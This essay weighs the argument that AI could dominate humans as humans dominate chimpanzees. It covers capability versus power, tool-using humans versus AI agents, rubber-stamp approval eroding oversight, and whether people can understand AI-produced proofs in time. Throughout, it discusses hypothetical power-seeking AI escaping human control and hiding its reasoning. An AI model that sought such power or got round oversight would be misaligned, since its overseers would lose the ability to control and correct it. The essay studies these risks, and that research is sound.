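# Why humans with AI tools are unlike chimpanzees facing humans

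## The chimpanzee comparison and what it would need to hold for AI

The chimpanzee argument is an analogy about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but humans are smarter and hold nearly all the power. For example, whether wild chimpanzees keep their forest depends on human decisions in which the chimpanzees take no part. Proponents infer that an AI somewhat smarter than people would have the same kind of power over people.

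The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the comparison in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009). He wrote that humans owe their position on Earth to their brains rather than their muscles or teeth, and that machines may one day have better brains. The Oxford Martin School's summary of his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, replaces the chimpanzees with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem", according to *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

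Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the argument in its usual form in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, who created the widely used AI programming library Keras, had complained that believers in runaway AI progress treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky replied that this was "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee."

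Yudkowsky uses the comparison mainly to check other people's arguments. When Chollet objects that every mind depends on its environment, or that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, Yudkowsky replies that the same is true of chimpanzees and did not stop humans from far surpassing them. The comparison works as an existence proof that minds can differ enormously in what they achieve, and an argument that rules out a mind far above the human level should not also rule out humans. But it doesn't show how much smarter an AI would have to be to gain a similar advantage over humans. The AI Yudkowsky imagines in his reply has a brain 100 times the size of the mathematician John von Neumann's and thinks a million times faster. The claim that a slight edge would be enough is stronger and needs separate support.

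### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Humans and chimpanzees differ little in their biology.
2. The difference that mattered was cognitive.
3. That difference gave humans overwhelming power over chimpanzees.
4. AI will exceed humans by a comparable step.
5. AI will therefore gain overwhelming power over humans.

The chimpanzee comparison depends on what counts as a "comparable" step. If the human advantage came from a particular ability, then a comparable step for AI would be a gain in that ability, or in something that works like it, and a higher score on a general scale of cleverness may not count.

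The list also assumes that AI would want something. Humans have drives of their own, but software may be only a *tool*, which does bounded tasks that a person sets, and not an *agent*, which pursues goals over many steps by itself. Richard Ngo calls the overall argument the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where "AGI" means artificial general intelligence. In the recap, he adds the missing steps by arguing that the AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, and that those goals will by default differ from what people want. Someone could accept all five lines above and still reject either step, though proponents accept both. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, regard losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

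### Genomes, brains and dates

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky says the two species share 95 percent of their genetic material. The new sequences complicate that figure, because across the apes in the study, between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of a genome would not align one-to-one with its relatives' genomes. Much of the mismatch is in repetitive stretches of DNA, which are hard to align. The counts of protein-coding genes are similar, with slightly more than 1,000 genes gained, duplicated or lost relative to humans out of some 22,000 to 24,000. The claim that the two species "differ little" genetically is therefore still roughly right. But the percentage is a poor guide to how much the differences matter, since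 a handful of genes can have a large effect. Yoo and colleagues also identified genes that only humans have and that other work links to the evolution of the frontal cortex.

Chimpanzee brains average 405 millilitres and those of living humans 1,330, a little over three times as much, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). Larger brains very probably made humans more able. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) notes that larger brains tend to have more neurons, and treats the expansion as the basis of large cognitive gains. But human brains have shrunk by about a tenth since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago, and human power grew most over that same period. The 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the Pleistocene average 1,499 millilitres. Neanderthal brains, at 1,415 millilitres, were also larger than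 those of living humans.

The dates also support this. Modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, after some 96 percent of the species' history had passed. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and experimental science in its modern form about 400. The writer David Chapman, quoted by a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post on this analogy, overstates the point when he concludes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. By the time farming began, foragers with fire, spears and cooked food had settled every continent except Antarctica, and no other ape has done anything similar. Still, people with brains at least as large as today's lived for most of their history without cities, metal or medicine. The usual explanation is *cumulative culture*, meaning knowledge and techniques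 that people pass on and improve over generations instead of having to rediscover them.

The claim that the decisive difference was cognitive is therefore true but ambiguous. It could mean that each human thinks far better than each chimpanzee, or that humans are far better at pooling what they think. Individual humans are less consistently superior than people tend to assume. Magnus Vinding points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that chimpanzees have better working memory and apparently beat humans at some video games, including ones with complex mazes. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats the matter as unsettled. It lists evidence that would strengthen the argument, such as specific measures on which individual humans are radically superior to apes, and proof that individual ability rather than the sharing of innovations accounts for human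 success.

There is also no general rule that cleverer animals dominate. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than the leopards and lions they live alongside, but are fairly often killed by them. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths. The human case is a sample of one, and *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* reads it as evidence of a threshold that humans crossed and other animals did not. It leaves open whether there is another threshold above the human level, which seems right, since one observed crossing can't settle the question.

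The size of a comparable step is hard to measure because intelligence has no agreed unit, but chess skill has one, the Elo rating, in which the gap between two players predicts their results. Vinding gives about 300 for a beginner, 2,882 for the highest rating any human has reached and roughly 3,600 for perfect play, so the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. Yudkowsky instead pictures all humans as one tiny dot in the space of possible minds, and the MIRI reply uses the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about it. The two examples conflict less than they seem to, because a small board with fixed rules may well have a low limit on skill, and nobody knows where the limit is for research, persuasion or strategy. Even in chess, the gap of about 700 points between the best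 human and perfect play gives the human an expected score of only about 1.5 percent.

### Capability, power and the species-like gap

*Capability* is how well a system does tasks, and *power* is how far it can change the world as it wants. The chimpanzee argument infers power from capability, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people who accept that AI systems will be capable but doubt that they will be powerful.

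"Smarter than a human" is a loose phrase because capability is uneven. A calculator is better than everyone at sums, but that doesn't let it dominate anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that capability is uneven but deny that this matters much. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a brother who is better at one thing and a sister who is better at two thousand, and find it silly to call the two equally capable. That is fair when the lead is broad, but when it is narrow, it matters which skills are missing.

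A *modestly superhuman AI* is somewhat more capable than the most capable individual human, but not more capable than all of humanity combined. It falls well short of what Bostrom calls superintelligence, which "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". One commenter on the forum post observes that people switch between "as intelligent as a human" and "as intelligent as humanity" without noticing. How far apart those two levels are is disputed. Yudkowsky argues that human brains combine poorly, citing a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. The match does show this for a single line of play, where the best move is worth more than many good ones, but a country or company gets its strength from people doing different things at once.

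A *species-like gap* is a difference in power so large that the weaker side cannot resist, bargain with or understand the stronger. Chimpanzees facing humans cannot do any of these things, and each inability has a practical meaning for people.

Resistance means being able to stop the other side or inflict losses on it. Bostrom has remarked that chimpanzees had reasons to switch humanity off but never did, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. For people facing an AI, resistance could mean cutting the power to a data centre, freezing an account, or keeping an intruder out of a network. If such measures work against a modestly superhuman AI even part of the time, and inflict losses it cannot ignore, the gap between people and that AI is smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

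Bargaining requires something to offer or withhold, and a way to ensure that both sides keep a deal. Chimpanzees have neither. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* disputes the assumption that a stronger species must be a disaster for a weaker one, arguing that relations between unequal parties can be mutualist, with each side supplying something the other values. People own the chips and run the power stations, which gives them a bargaining position for as long as an AI needs those things from them and cannot take them.

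Understanding is the hardest to define. Yudkowsky calls its absence "strong cognitive uncontainability", meaning that the stronger side solves problems with strategies that the weaker side could not recognise as solutions even after hearing them described. A person from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not know that it cools a house, because the design depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody had yet discovered. But that person could have learned the relation and a chimpanzee could not, so the term covers two kinds of incomprehension.

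A gap that falls short of this standard can still be catastrophic. Conquerors and coup plotters have destroyed people who understood them well, so evidence against a species-like gap is not evidence that AI is safe.

### Where the two cases differ

AI is developing inside a human civilisation, whereas humans did not develop inside a chimpanzee one. Several resulting differences might make the analogy fail.

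The *training data* for AI systems is largely what people have written and recorded, so these systems start with the products of cumulative culture, which early humans had to build up. This might hold them near the human level, or it might spare them the 300,000-year wait. People also choose which AI systems to build and how to train them, while chimpanzees never had such control over humans. Bostrom's book describes this chance to make the first move as humanity's one advantage.

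People also hold the *starting resources*, meaning the wealth, equipment, legal rights, positions and allies that a side has before a contest begins. An AI seeking power has to get it from existing owners, courts and armies.

People can also use AI systems themselves, whereas chimpanzees had no slightly weaker humans to work for them. *People with AI tools* (individuals and institutions that direct AI systems, including systems weaker than the strongest in existence) may be a much closer match for a modestly superhuman AI than people alone. How close depends on the *lag*, the time between the strongest AI reaching a given level of capability and the AI available to others reaching it.

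Finally, AI systems may not act as one side. The chimpanzee argument treats them as a rival species, a bloc that acts together against human interests. Yudkowsky writes in the MIRI reply that it matters little whether a computing system is a hundred agents or one, provided it behaves from outside as if it had coherent goals. Systems that different companies train and different people direct might not meet that condition.

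Other differences favour AI. In Bostrom's account, an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and each new copy of a machine mind starts with everything its predecessors knew, whereas a human child has to learn from scratch. Early humans had neither advantage over chimpanzees, so the analogy could understate the danger as easily as overstate it.

No single kind of evidence can decide among these. Argument can expose a hidden premise or a bad inference, but it cannot establish the size of an effect. The evolutionary record contains the only species-like gap anyone has observed, and nobody can rerun it with one factor changed. Experiments can change one factor at a time, comparing people, AI systems and the two together under controlled conditions, though mostly on short tasks with low stakes and no one fighting back. A formal model makes clear which quantities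 matter, such as whether a lead in capability outweighs a shortage of resources, but its results depend on the accuracy of its inputs. Games allow precise measurement of how much of a head start makes up for a given difference in skill, though only under fixed rules that neither player can break or rewrite. History has real, unrestrained contests for power, but every party to them was human, and chroniclers remember the spectacular conquests better than the failed ones. Deployed AI systems come closest to the actual case, but they show the balance only at current levels of capability, which are rising fast.

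## The argument that people with AI tools are the right comparison

People facing a strong AI could use other AI systems against it, so the chimpanzee argument may be wrong to compare AI with people who have no AI tools. Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), argues that people become more capable each time they get an AI ability as a tool. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), accept that AI will process information far better than people do, but doubt that this helps much in running a company or a country. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think the right thing to measure is power, not intelligence.

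### Alice, Bob and the shared stock of knowledge

Grace begins with the premise that intelligence made humans powerful. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary modern American. Fetching one pot of water could take Alice a whole day, while Bob can buy furniture, electronics and drinks shipped from other continents. Much of Bob's advantage came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also has many more people to cooperate with and better tools for cooperating, such as banks and instant messages, while Alice might have an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace thinks individual brilliance makes little difference even within one society, since modern geniuses live much like everyone else.

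If that is right, an AI with only human intelligence and no access to society would do about as well as Alice. But AI systems learn from human writing, and Grace's best guess is that they will be better than people at drawing on the shared stock and at coordinating. They could therefore have a larger advantage than a comparison of individual minds suggests.

Grace's other inference holds up better. Someone twice as smart as anybody else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann should likewise speed up a research programme without outdoing whole fields of science. But this argument applies only to a single modestly superhuman AI. Grace allows that many AI systems together could make great progress,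 and a developer with enough chips can run many copies.

She also asks who would benefit from an AI's work. An AI that does intellectual work for a company adds to the knowledge people share, and the company gets the money. The AI presumably earns no wages and may have no legal right to own or trade anything. So by default its work makes people more capable, including those who might later have to resist it.

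### Agents against people with tools

This is why Grace calls human-level capability a moving target. In her example, an AI agent that made pictures on its own initiative would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who had image generators. If people keep getting each new ability as a tool, agents may never have an overwhelming lead on the tasks that matter.

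Grace argues that a smaller gap between AI systems and people with tools makes any loss of control slower and easier to prevent, for instance by subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at a disadvantage in the economy. She doesn't claim that people with tools would win. Trust also favours people, because an employer who cannot tell what goals an AI agent has may prefer a person with a tool, even if the person performs somewhat worse.

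She lists three advantages that an agent would still have:

1. There may be no equivalent tool, for instance if developers cannot train a system to that level without producing an agent.
2. An agent knows the final goal and can fit every step to it, while a tool that does one part of a job cannot.
3. An agent uses its own abilities more smoothly than a person uses a separate device.

Grace illustrates the effect of a smoother interface by comparing people who can multiply in their heads with people who need a calculator. Quick mental arithmetic helps people buy cheaper groceries, because they won't get out a calculator for every item. It makes little difference to a large financial decision, where an extra minute on the calculator doesn't matter. She therefore expects agents to have an advantage in rapid dealings with people and in fast-changing strategic situations, and imagines tools doing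 most of the big one-off jobs, such as advanced science.

The problem with this reasoning is that human decisions take up a larger share of a project's time as the tools improve. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work by AI tools and 10 hours of human decisions, one after the other. An agent that makes the decisions instantly finishes in 100 hours instead of 110, a small advantage. If the tools become ten times faster, the person needs 20 hours and the agent 10, though the person is no worse at deciding than before. So people can slow a project substantially even when the agent is only modestly superhuman, or not superhuman at all. The effect is largest in work that is mostly thinking and typing, such as breaking into a computer network. It is much smaller when a project has to wait for concrete to set or patients to recover.

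Grace's picture of tool-based science is also out of date. In 2022 the best-known systems produced text or an image in response to a request and then stopped. Companies now sell agents that take on a whole job and carry out many steps, and researchers use them. The line between tool and agent has blurred, since a person's most useful "tool" is often an agent that follows instructions.

The strongest abilities may be available to people only in systems that could have goals of their own, and using those abilities would then mean trusting the system. Barak and Edelman hope that researchers can extract useful short-term components from an agent and leave its long-term aims behind. They note that some components of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, inspired improvements to the conventional chess engine Stockfish. But borrowing ideas for a chess engine is very different from removing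 a general agent's goals. Against a modestly superhuman AI, people could fall back on a slightly weaker system that they trust more, and accept that it lags behind. If the AI were far stronger, there might be no trusted system near its level.

### Two firms with the same engineers

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. Both firms can use the same AI systems for programming, design and analysis, so AI's superiority in those tasks doesn't give the all-AI firm an advantage. Any advantage has to come from the person or system in charge.

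The thought experiment depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge that carries a given load and choosing shares for next week's return are short-term goals, because someone can grade the result fairly soon. Raising a company's value over the next decade and taking over the world are long-term goals. Barak and Edelman's short-term AI includes more than what people usually call tools. It also covers systems that act by themselves, such as one that drives a car or places trades. An agent that spends days writing a program to a customer's specification counts too, so today's agents haven't made the distinction obsolete.

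They argue that building a powerful AI with long-term goals would not be enough to make people lose control. Such systems would also have to dominate all others in several key fields, so that anyone who used only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. Otherwise the people the AI had to defeat would be nearly as well equipped as the AI.

An AI could advise a firm on strategy or run the firm itself. As an adviser, it could simulate the effects of different decisions and recommend one whose reasoning people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. As chief executive, it could follow a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after searching through a huge number of possible replies. The firm would have to follow such a strategy blindly for years before it saw any benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt that a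 sensible board would agree to this, and they see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that nobody has explained why AI could do every other job but not manage other AIs. Companies could pay managers to record their work and then train AI on the recordings. This argument applies to modestly superhuman AI, and it is a good reason not to assume that people will always be better at directing AI. But in the two-firm case, if the AI chief executive is somewhat better than the human one and everything else is equal, the all-AI firm should do only somewhat better, which is a much smaller gap than the one between chimpanzees and humans.

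Chess suggests how the human contribution might disappear. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, and presume that the human would now be superfluous. A person can still match an engine playing alone by accepting every move from an equally strong engine. The team falls behind only when the person overrules the engine and is wrong. Chief executives with AI advisers face the same choice, since they give up control if they defer and may perform worse if they overrule the adviser. The person will often know something relevant that a modestly superhuman adviser does not, and a wrong decision need not be ruinous, but if the adviser is far stronger, the person could be wrong in nearly every disagreement.

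### How far ahead planning pays

Barak and Edelman doubt the AI chief executive mainly because the world is unpredictable. A complex weather model forecasts the next few days much better than a simple rule of thumb. Further ahead, its errors grow until it does no better than a simple baseline, and extra computing power stops helping. They expect something similar in companies, economies and politics, where many hard-to-predict people interact over years. A better mind would then gain most over medium timescales and little over long ones. They support this with Swedish test scores, on which the chief executives of large firms average lower than doctors.

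They also had a technical reason to expect AI to stay weak at long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. When the reward comes only after many steps, and each step may lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching it shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1 percent chance of failure at each step, a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, so the system rarely gets a reward to learn from.

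The mathematics still holds, but the conclusion is less convincing now. When the two wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it to train leading models in mathematics, programming and tasks with many steps. They start from models that have already learned a great deal from human text and so make fewer fatal mistakes. If the chance of failure per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the same 1,000-step run succeeds 37 percent of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make it possible to train models on much longer tasks.

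The argument from unpredictability doesn't depend on how an AI is trained, because a chaotic world limits every planner. But it doesn't limit strategy to the same degree as forecasting. A firm that can't predict demand three years ahead can keep cash in reserve and change its plans when the market changes. An AI could run such a firm well by noticing changes early and responding sensibly, without a hidden ten-year plan, and even a modestly superhuman AI might do this better than a person.

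One reader who commented on the essay objects that an AI would need only one long-range scheme that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. This is logically correct, but an AI that had to go through thousands of failures to find that scheme would run a high risk of exposure. Another commenter disputes how Barak and Edelman sort jobs, since scientists pursue research programmes for decades while many executives think about the next quarter. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, laid out an approach to the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

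These objections leave Barak and Edelman with a narrower claim than the one they set out to defend. Because societies are unpredictable, an AI is unlikely to win by planning far into the future. That unpredictability gives people much less protection against an AI that repeatedly makes slightly better short-term decisions than they do.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate species. They argue that power, not intelligence, determines AI's effect on the world. They don't think AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who act with its help, because humans can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

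Everyday examples support separating intelligence from power. The forum post *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* gives the example of Donald Trump, whose power comes from heading a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, regardless of what his brain could achieve alone. Kapoor similarly said on a podcast summarised by the Carnegie Endowment that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have power in the real world.

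Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, use radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and according to Narayanan the reason does not seem to be any identified ability in which radiologists beat AI. The example shows that an institution can keep people in charge of work that a machine does well. But the scan-reading software was not trying to replace anyone, so we can learn little from the example about an AI that seeks power.

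Narayanan also argues that most tasks are unlike chess. In chess, computation limits human play, and machines have plenty of it. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research it is missing knowledge. Grace makes a similar point about how much room there is to improve on human performance, noting that a fork is already about as good as a fork can be. But she thinks AI could probably beat people at competitive tasks, where success depends on being better than the opponent. A struggle for power is competitive, so the tasks that decide who is in control could resemble chess even if, as Narayanan says, most tasks don't.

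The claim that people with AI include the AI's abilities is also weak because it assumes that the AI works for them. If a company's AI does what the company wants, its abilities can reasonably be counted as the company's. The chimpanzee argument is about an AI that pursues something else, so its abilities belong on the other side of the comparison, and people would have only the systems that still worked for them. This objection applies to modestly superhuman AI as much as to anything stronger, and it makes the dispute about which systems people can rely on. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool, yet it supports a similar policy, because defenders must keep up if adversaries are using AI to improve their attacks.

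Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Foresight and persuasion are among the most useful skills in a contest for power, so if AI clearly outperformed such people at either, that would count heavily against their position.

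### Approval without control

A person can keep the final say over an AI and still lose power to it. If a manager approves 500 recommendations a day without studying them, the manager has formal authority, but the AI, or whoever set its goals, decides what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They write that requiring a person to approve every action usually removes much of the benefit of automation, so the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system.

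They conclude that approving every action is an extreme form of oversight, and they expect people to develop better ones. A bank controls its staff through spending limits, audits and separate duties, without having its chairman sign every payment. Such controls can work on an AI that is better at the job than its supervisors, much as they work on a trader who understands the market better than the auditor does. They are less reassuring for a far stronger AI, which might find gaps nobody had thought of. The pressure to loosen them begins well before AI is superhuman, because checks take time and a competitor may skip them.

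### Self-improvement and the 2026 position

The best-known critics of Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on AI systems much stronger than today's. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sets out its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to begin repeatedly improving itself within 2 to 10 years. It thinks that by the end of this process, models would be so capable that today's arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter.

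If AI needs a period of self-improvement before the ordinary limits stop constraining it, then those limits do constrain a modestly superhuman AI. The reply therefore doesn't support the usual chimpanzee argument, in which a slight advantage is enough. It still matters in practice if the modestly superhuman stage is short, because people would have little time to make use of that stage.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI. An AI cannot get a bank licence, the results of a clinical trial or a court's permission by changing its own design. This argument is convincing as long as the people who control those things refuse to hand them over, but a much more capable AI might persuade them or offer them something they want.

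Their emphasis has since shifted. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one that self-improvement might bring. He also denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society.

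Kapoor and colleagues base part of their case on a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. They had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI improves most where someone can grade the work. The result applies to particular models in 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

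They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. People with AI tools can stay close to the strongest AI only if that continues. If a developer kept its best system to itself for a year while improving it, everyone outside the company would face that system with last year's tools.

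## Whether people can understand what a more capable AI does

Even the latest AI tools are of limited use to people who can't follow what the strongest AI is doing. Chimpanzees can see a logging crew arrive, but they can't grasp, even in outline, that a company bought the land or that a court might stop the sale. If a modestly superhuman AI left people equally lost, they wouldn't know what to use their tools on.

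### Steps from zero to one

Vinding argues that people facing a more capable AI are not in the position of chimpanzees facing humans. Individual humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in that they can learn language, rely heavily on learning from others and cooperate closely within their group. Over thousands of years, these traits gave humans two abilities that chimpanzees lack altogether: symbolic language, which can represent ideas as abstract as natural selection, and cumulative technology, the material side of cumulative culture.

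Vinding describes some human advances as steps from zero to one and argues that nobody can take them again. Physicists already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a smarter mind could improve the predictions only slightly. Biologists have already discovered evolution. Humans once harvested no energy beyond what they digested and now use hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, so an AI could only increase an amount that is already large.

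Vinding quotes two writers in support. The economist Robin Hanson disputes the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He argues that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly, he says, and their sciences of mind cover many possible minds, including some far more capable than their own. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, considers a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer built around a star. He can calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime, and he expects its parts to compete because its resources are finite.

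Someone can know what kind of thing a mind is and what limits it without knowing its particular plan. For example, someone who knows that a rival company wants profit and must obey the laws of physics still doesn't know what the company will launch next spring.

Every first step happens only once, so the claim that the steps cannot be repeated does not rule out other steps that nobody has taken. People who lived before writing could hardly have known that they lacked it. Vinding thinks further advances will probably matter less than the original leap, which is a reasonable guess.

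Vinding's account of when the leap happened is more useful. Early humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics, but they had no one to teach them. Like the person from 1517 looking at the air conditioner design, they had the capacity to understand but lacked the concepts, which people can learn if they have time.

### The universality argument

A more ambitious argument is based on an idea from computing. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. It cannot check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long formulas, because it would have to count without limit. With an unlimited tape to write on and suitable rules, the machine can become *universal*, meaning it can run any program that any other computer can. Past that threshold, a better computer is only faster or has more memory.

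Barak and Edelman suggest that humans have crossed a similar threshold. They compare people to the cells of a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell stores almost nothing and follows a fixed rule. Enough cells together can simulate any machine, so what the system can do depends on its total resources, not on the complexity of one cell. They think individual intelligence stopped limiting humanity's achievements once people had language, which fits Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob.

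The physicist David Deutsch takes the idea further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), calling people "universal explainers". According to Deutsch, a person can in principle understand anything that any other mind can. Other minds might be faster or have more memory, but people can make up for both with technology.

The theorems about universal machines assume unlimited time and storage. With those, a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computer program by hand. But a language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, does roughly 200 billion sums for each word or part of a word. At one sum every ten seconds, the person would need more than 60,000 years to work out the first word, and would still not know why the model produced it. Deutsch's claim is about understanding, which requires more than carrying out a computation.

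Differences between people also cast doubt on universality. Many people never learn quantum physics, and if they couldn't, the threshold for universal understanding would have to lie within the human range. Defenders of universality can answer that these people would succeed with enough time and good teachers. That may be true, but hardly anyone spends decades trying. Some explanations may also have too many interacting parts for a person to hold in mind at once. Even if the person could check every part on paper, they wouldn't see how the whole works.

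Barak and Edelman also argue, without relying on universality, that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, yet undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. A very capable AI could likewise explain its reasoning to a much simpler checker. This works only if the AI is willing to explain its reasoning honestly. The reasoning must also have a short explanation, which their own example of a queen sacrifice in chess lacks.

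### Understanding that comes too late

Even if Deutsch is right that people could eventually understand anything an AI does, in a contest they would have to understand it in time to respond. Codebreakers who need a month to read an order for tomorrow's attack are no better prepared for it than people who can't read the order at all. A large enough gap in how efficiently people and AIs understand things can therefore be as decisive as a gap in what they can understand.

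People can also fall further behind AI while they study its results. If AI systems produce 100 important results a month and experts can digest 10, the experts have a backlog of 1,080 after a year. If no new results arrived, they would still need nine more years to clear it at that pace. A modestly superhuman AI could create such a backlog even if people were able to understand every one of its ideas.

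But an extra month would help the codebreakers, while chimpanzees would gain nothing from a month's notice of a land sale. If the gap between people and AI is one of efficiency, people can narrow it by slowing things down. A bank can hold large transfers for two days, and a regulator can refuse to approve a design until its own engineers understand it. Such delays work as long as people control something the AI needs and are willing to accept the drawbacks of waiting.

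### Mathematics in 2026

People have a better chance of understanding what an AI has done in mathematics than in most other fields, because the problems are precise, experts have studied them for years, and the AI has to write down its steps. Even so, results from autumn 2026 range from a proof that experts soon understood to one that may take them years to understand.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, is at the easier end. It concerns polynomials in many variables, where each variable is 0 or 1 and the polynomial's value stays between 0 and 1. A variable's *influence* is roughly how much the value tends to change when that variable flips. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if the value varies appreciably, at least one variable must have substantial influence. That variable's influence would have a minimum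 that depends only on the polynomial's degree, *d*, and shrinks no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of *d*.

The conjecture would limit the advantage of quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm looks up bits of its input *T* times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in those bits. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, fill in its value and repeat until the polynomial hardly varies, and can then estimate the answer. If the conjecture is true, the number of lookups this takes grows only as a power of *T*. Quantum computers would therefore need at most polynomially fewer lookups than ordinary ones to answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

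In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, showing that some variable has an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but trusted it because Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, had certified it, and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. Guy Blanc of MIT and three Stanford researchers had also written an exposition for others. So people could follow the proof, even though no one had found one in 17 years.

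OpenAI's release of hundreds of results on October 6 was harder to understand. When Aaronson (2026) described it the next day in *The Mathocalypse*, humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate well. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". Still, on the evening of the release Moshkovitz could tell that the proof used a new, recursive kind of code and could explain how it differed from the codes experts knew. Moshkovitz also used OpenAI's Astra model to assemble claims scattered through the paper.

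AI can also make its own work easier to follow. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that the theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song took the main ideas for a new graph algorithm from AI, checked the argument carefully and then simplified it themselves.

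At the other extreme, the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days just to read it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas and wonders how many more such results will appear in the meantime.

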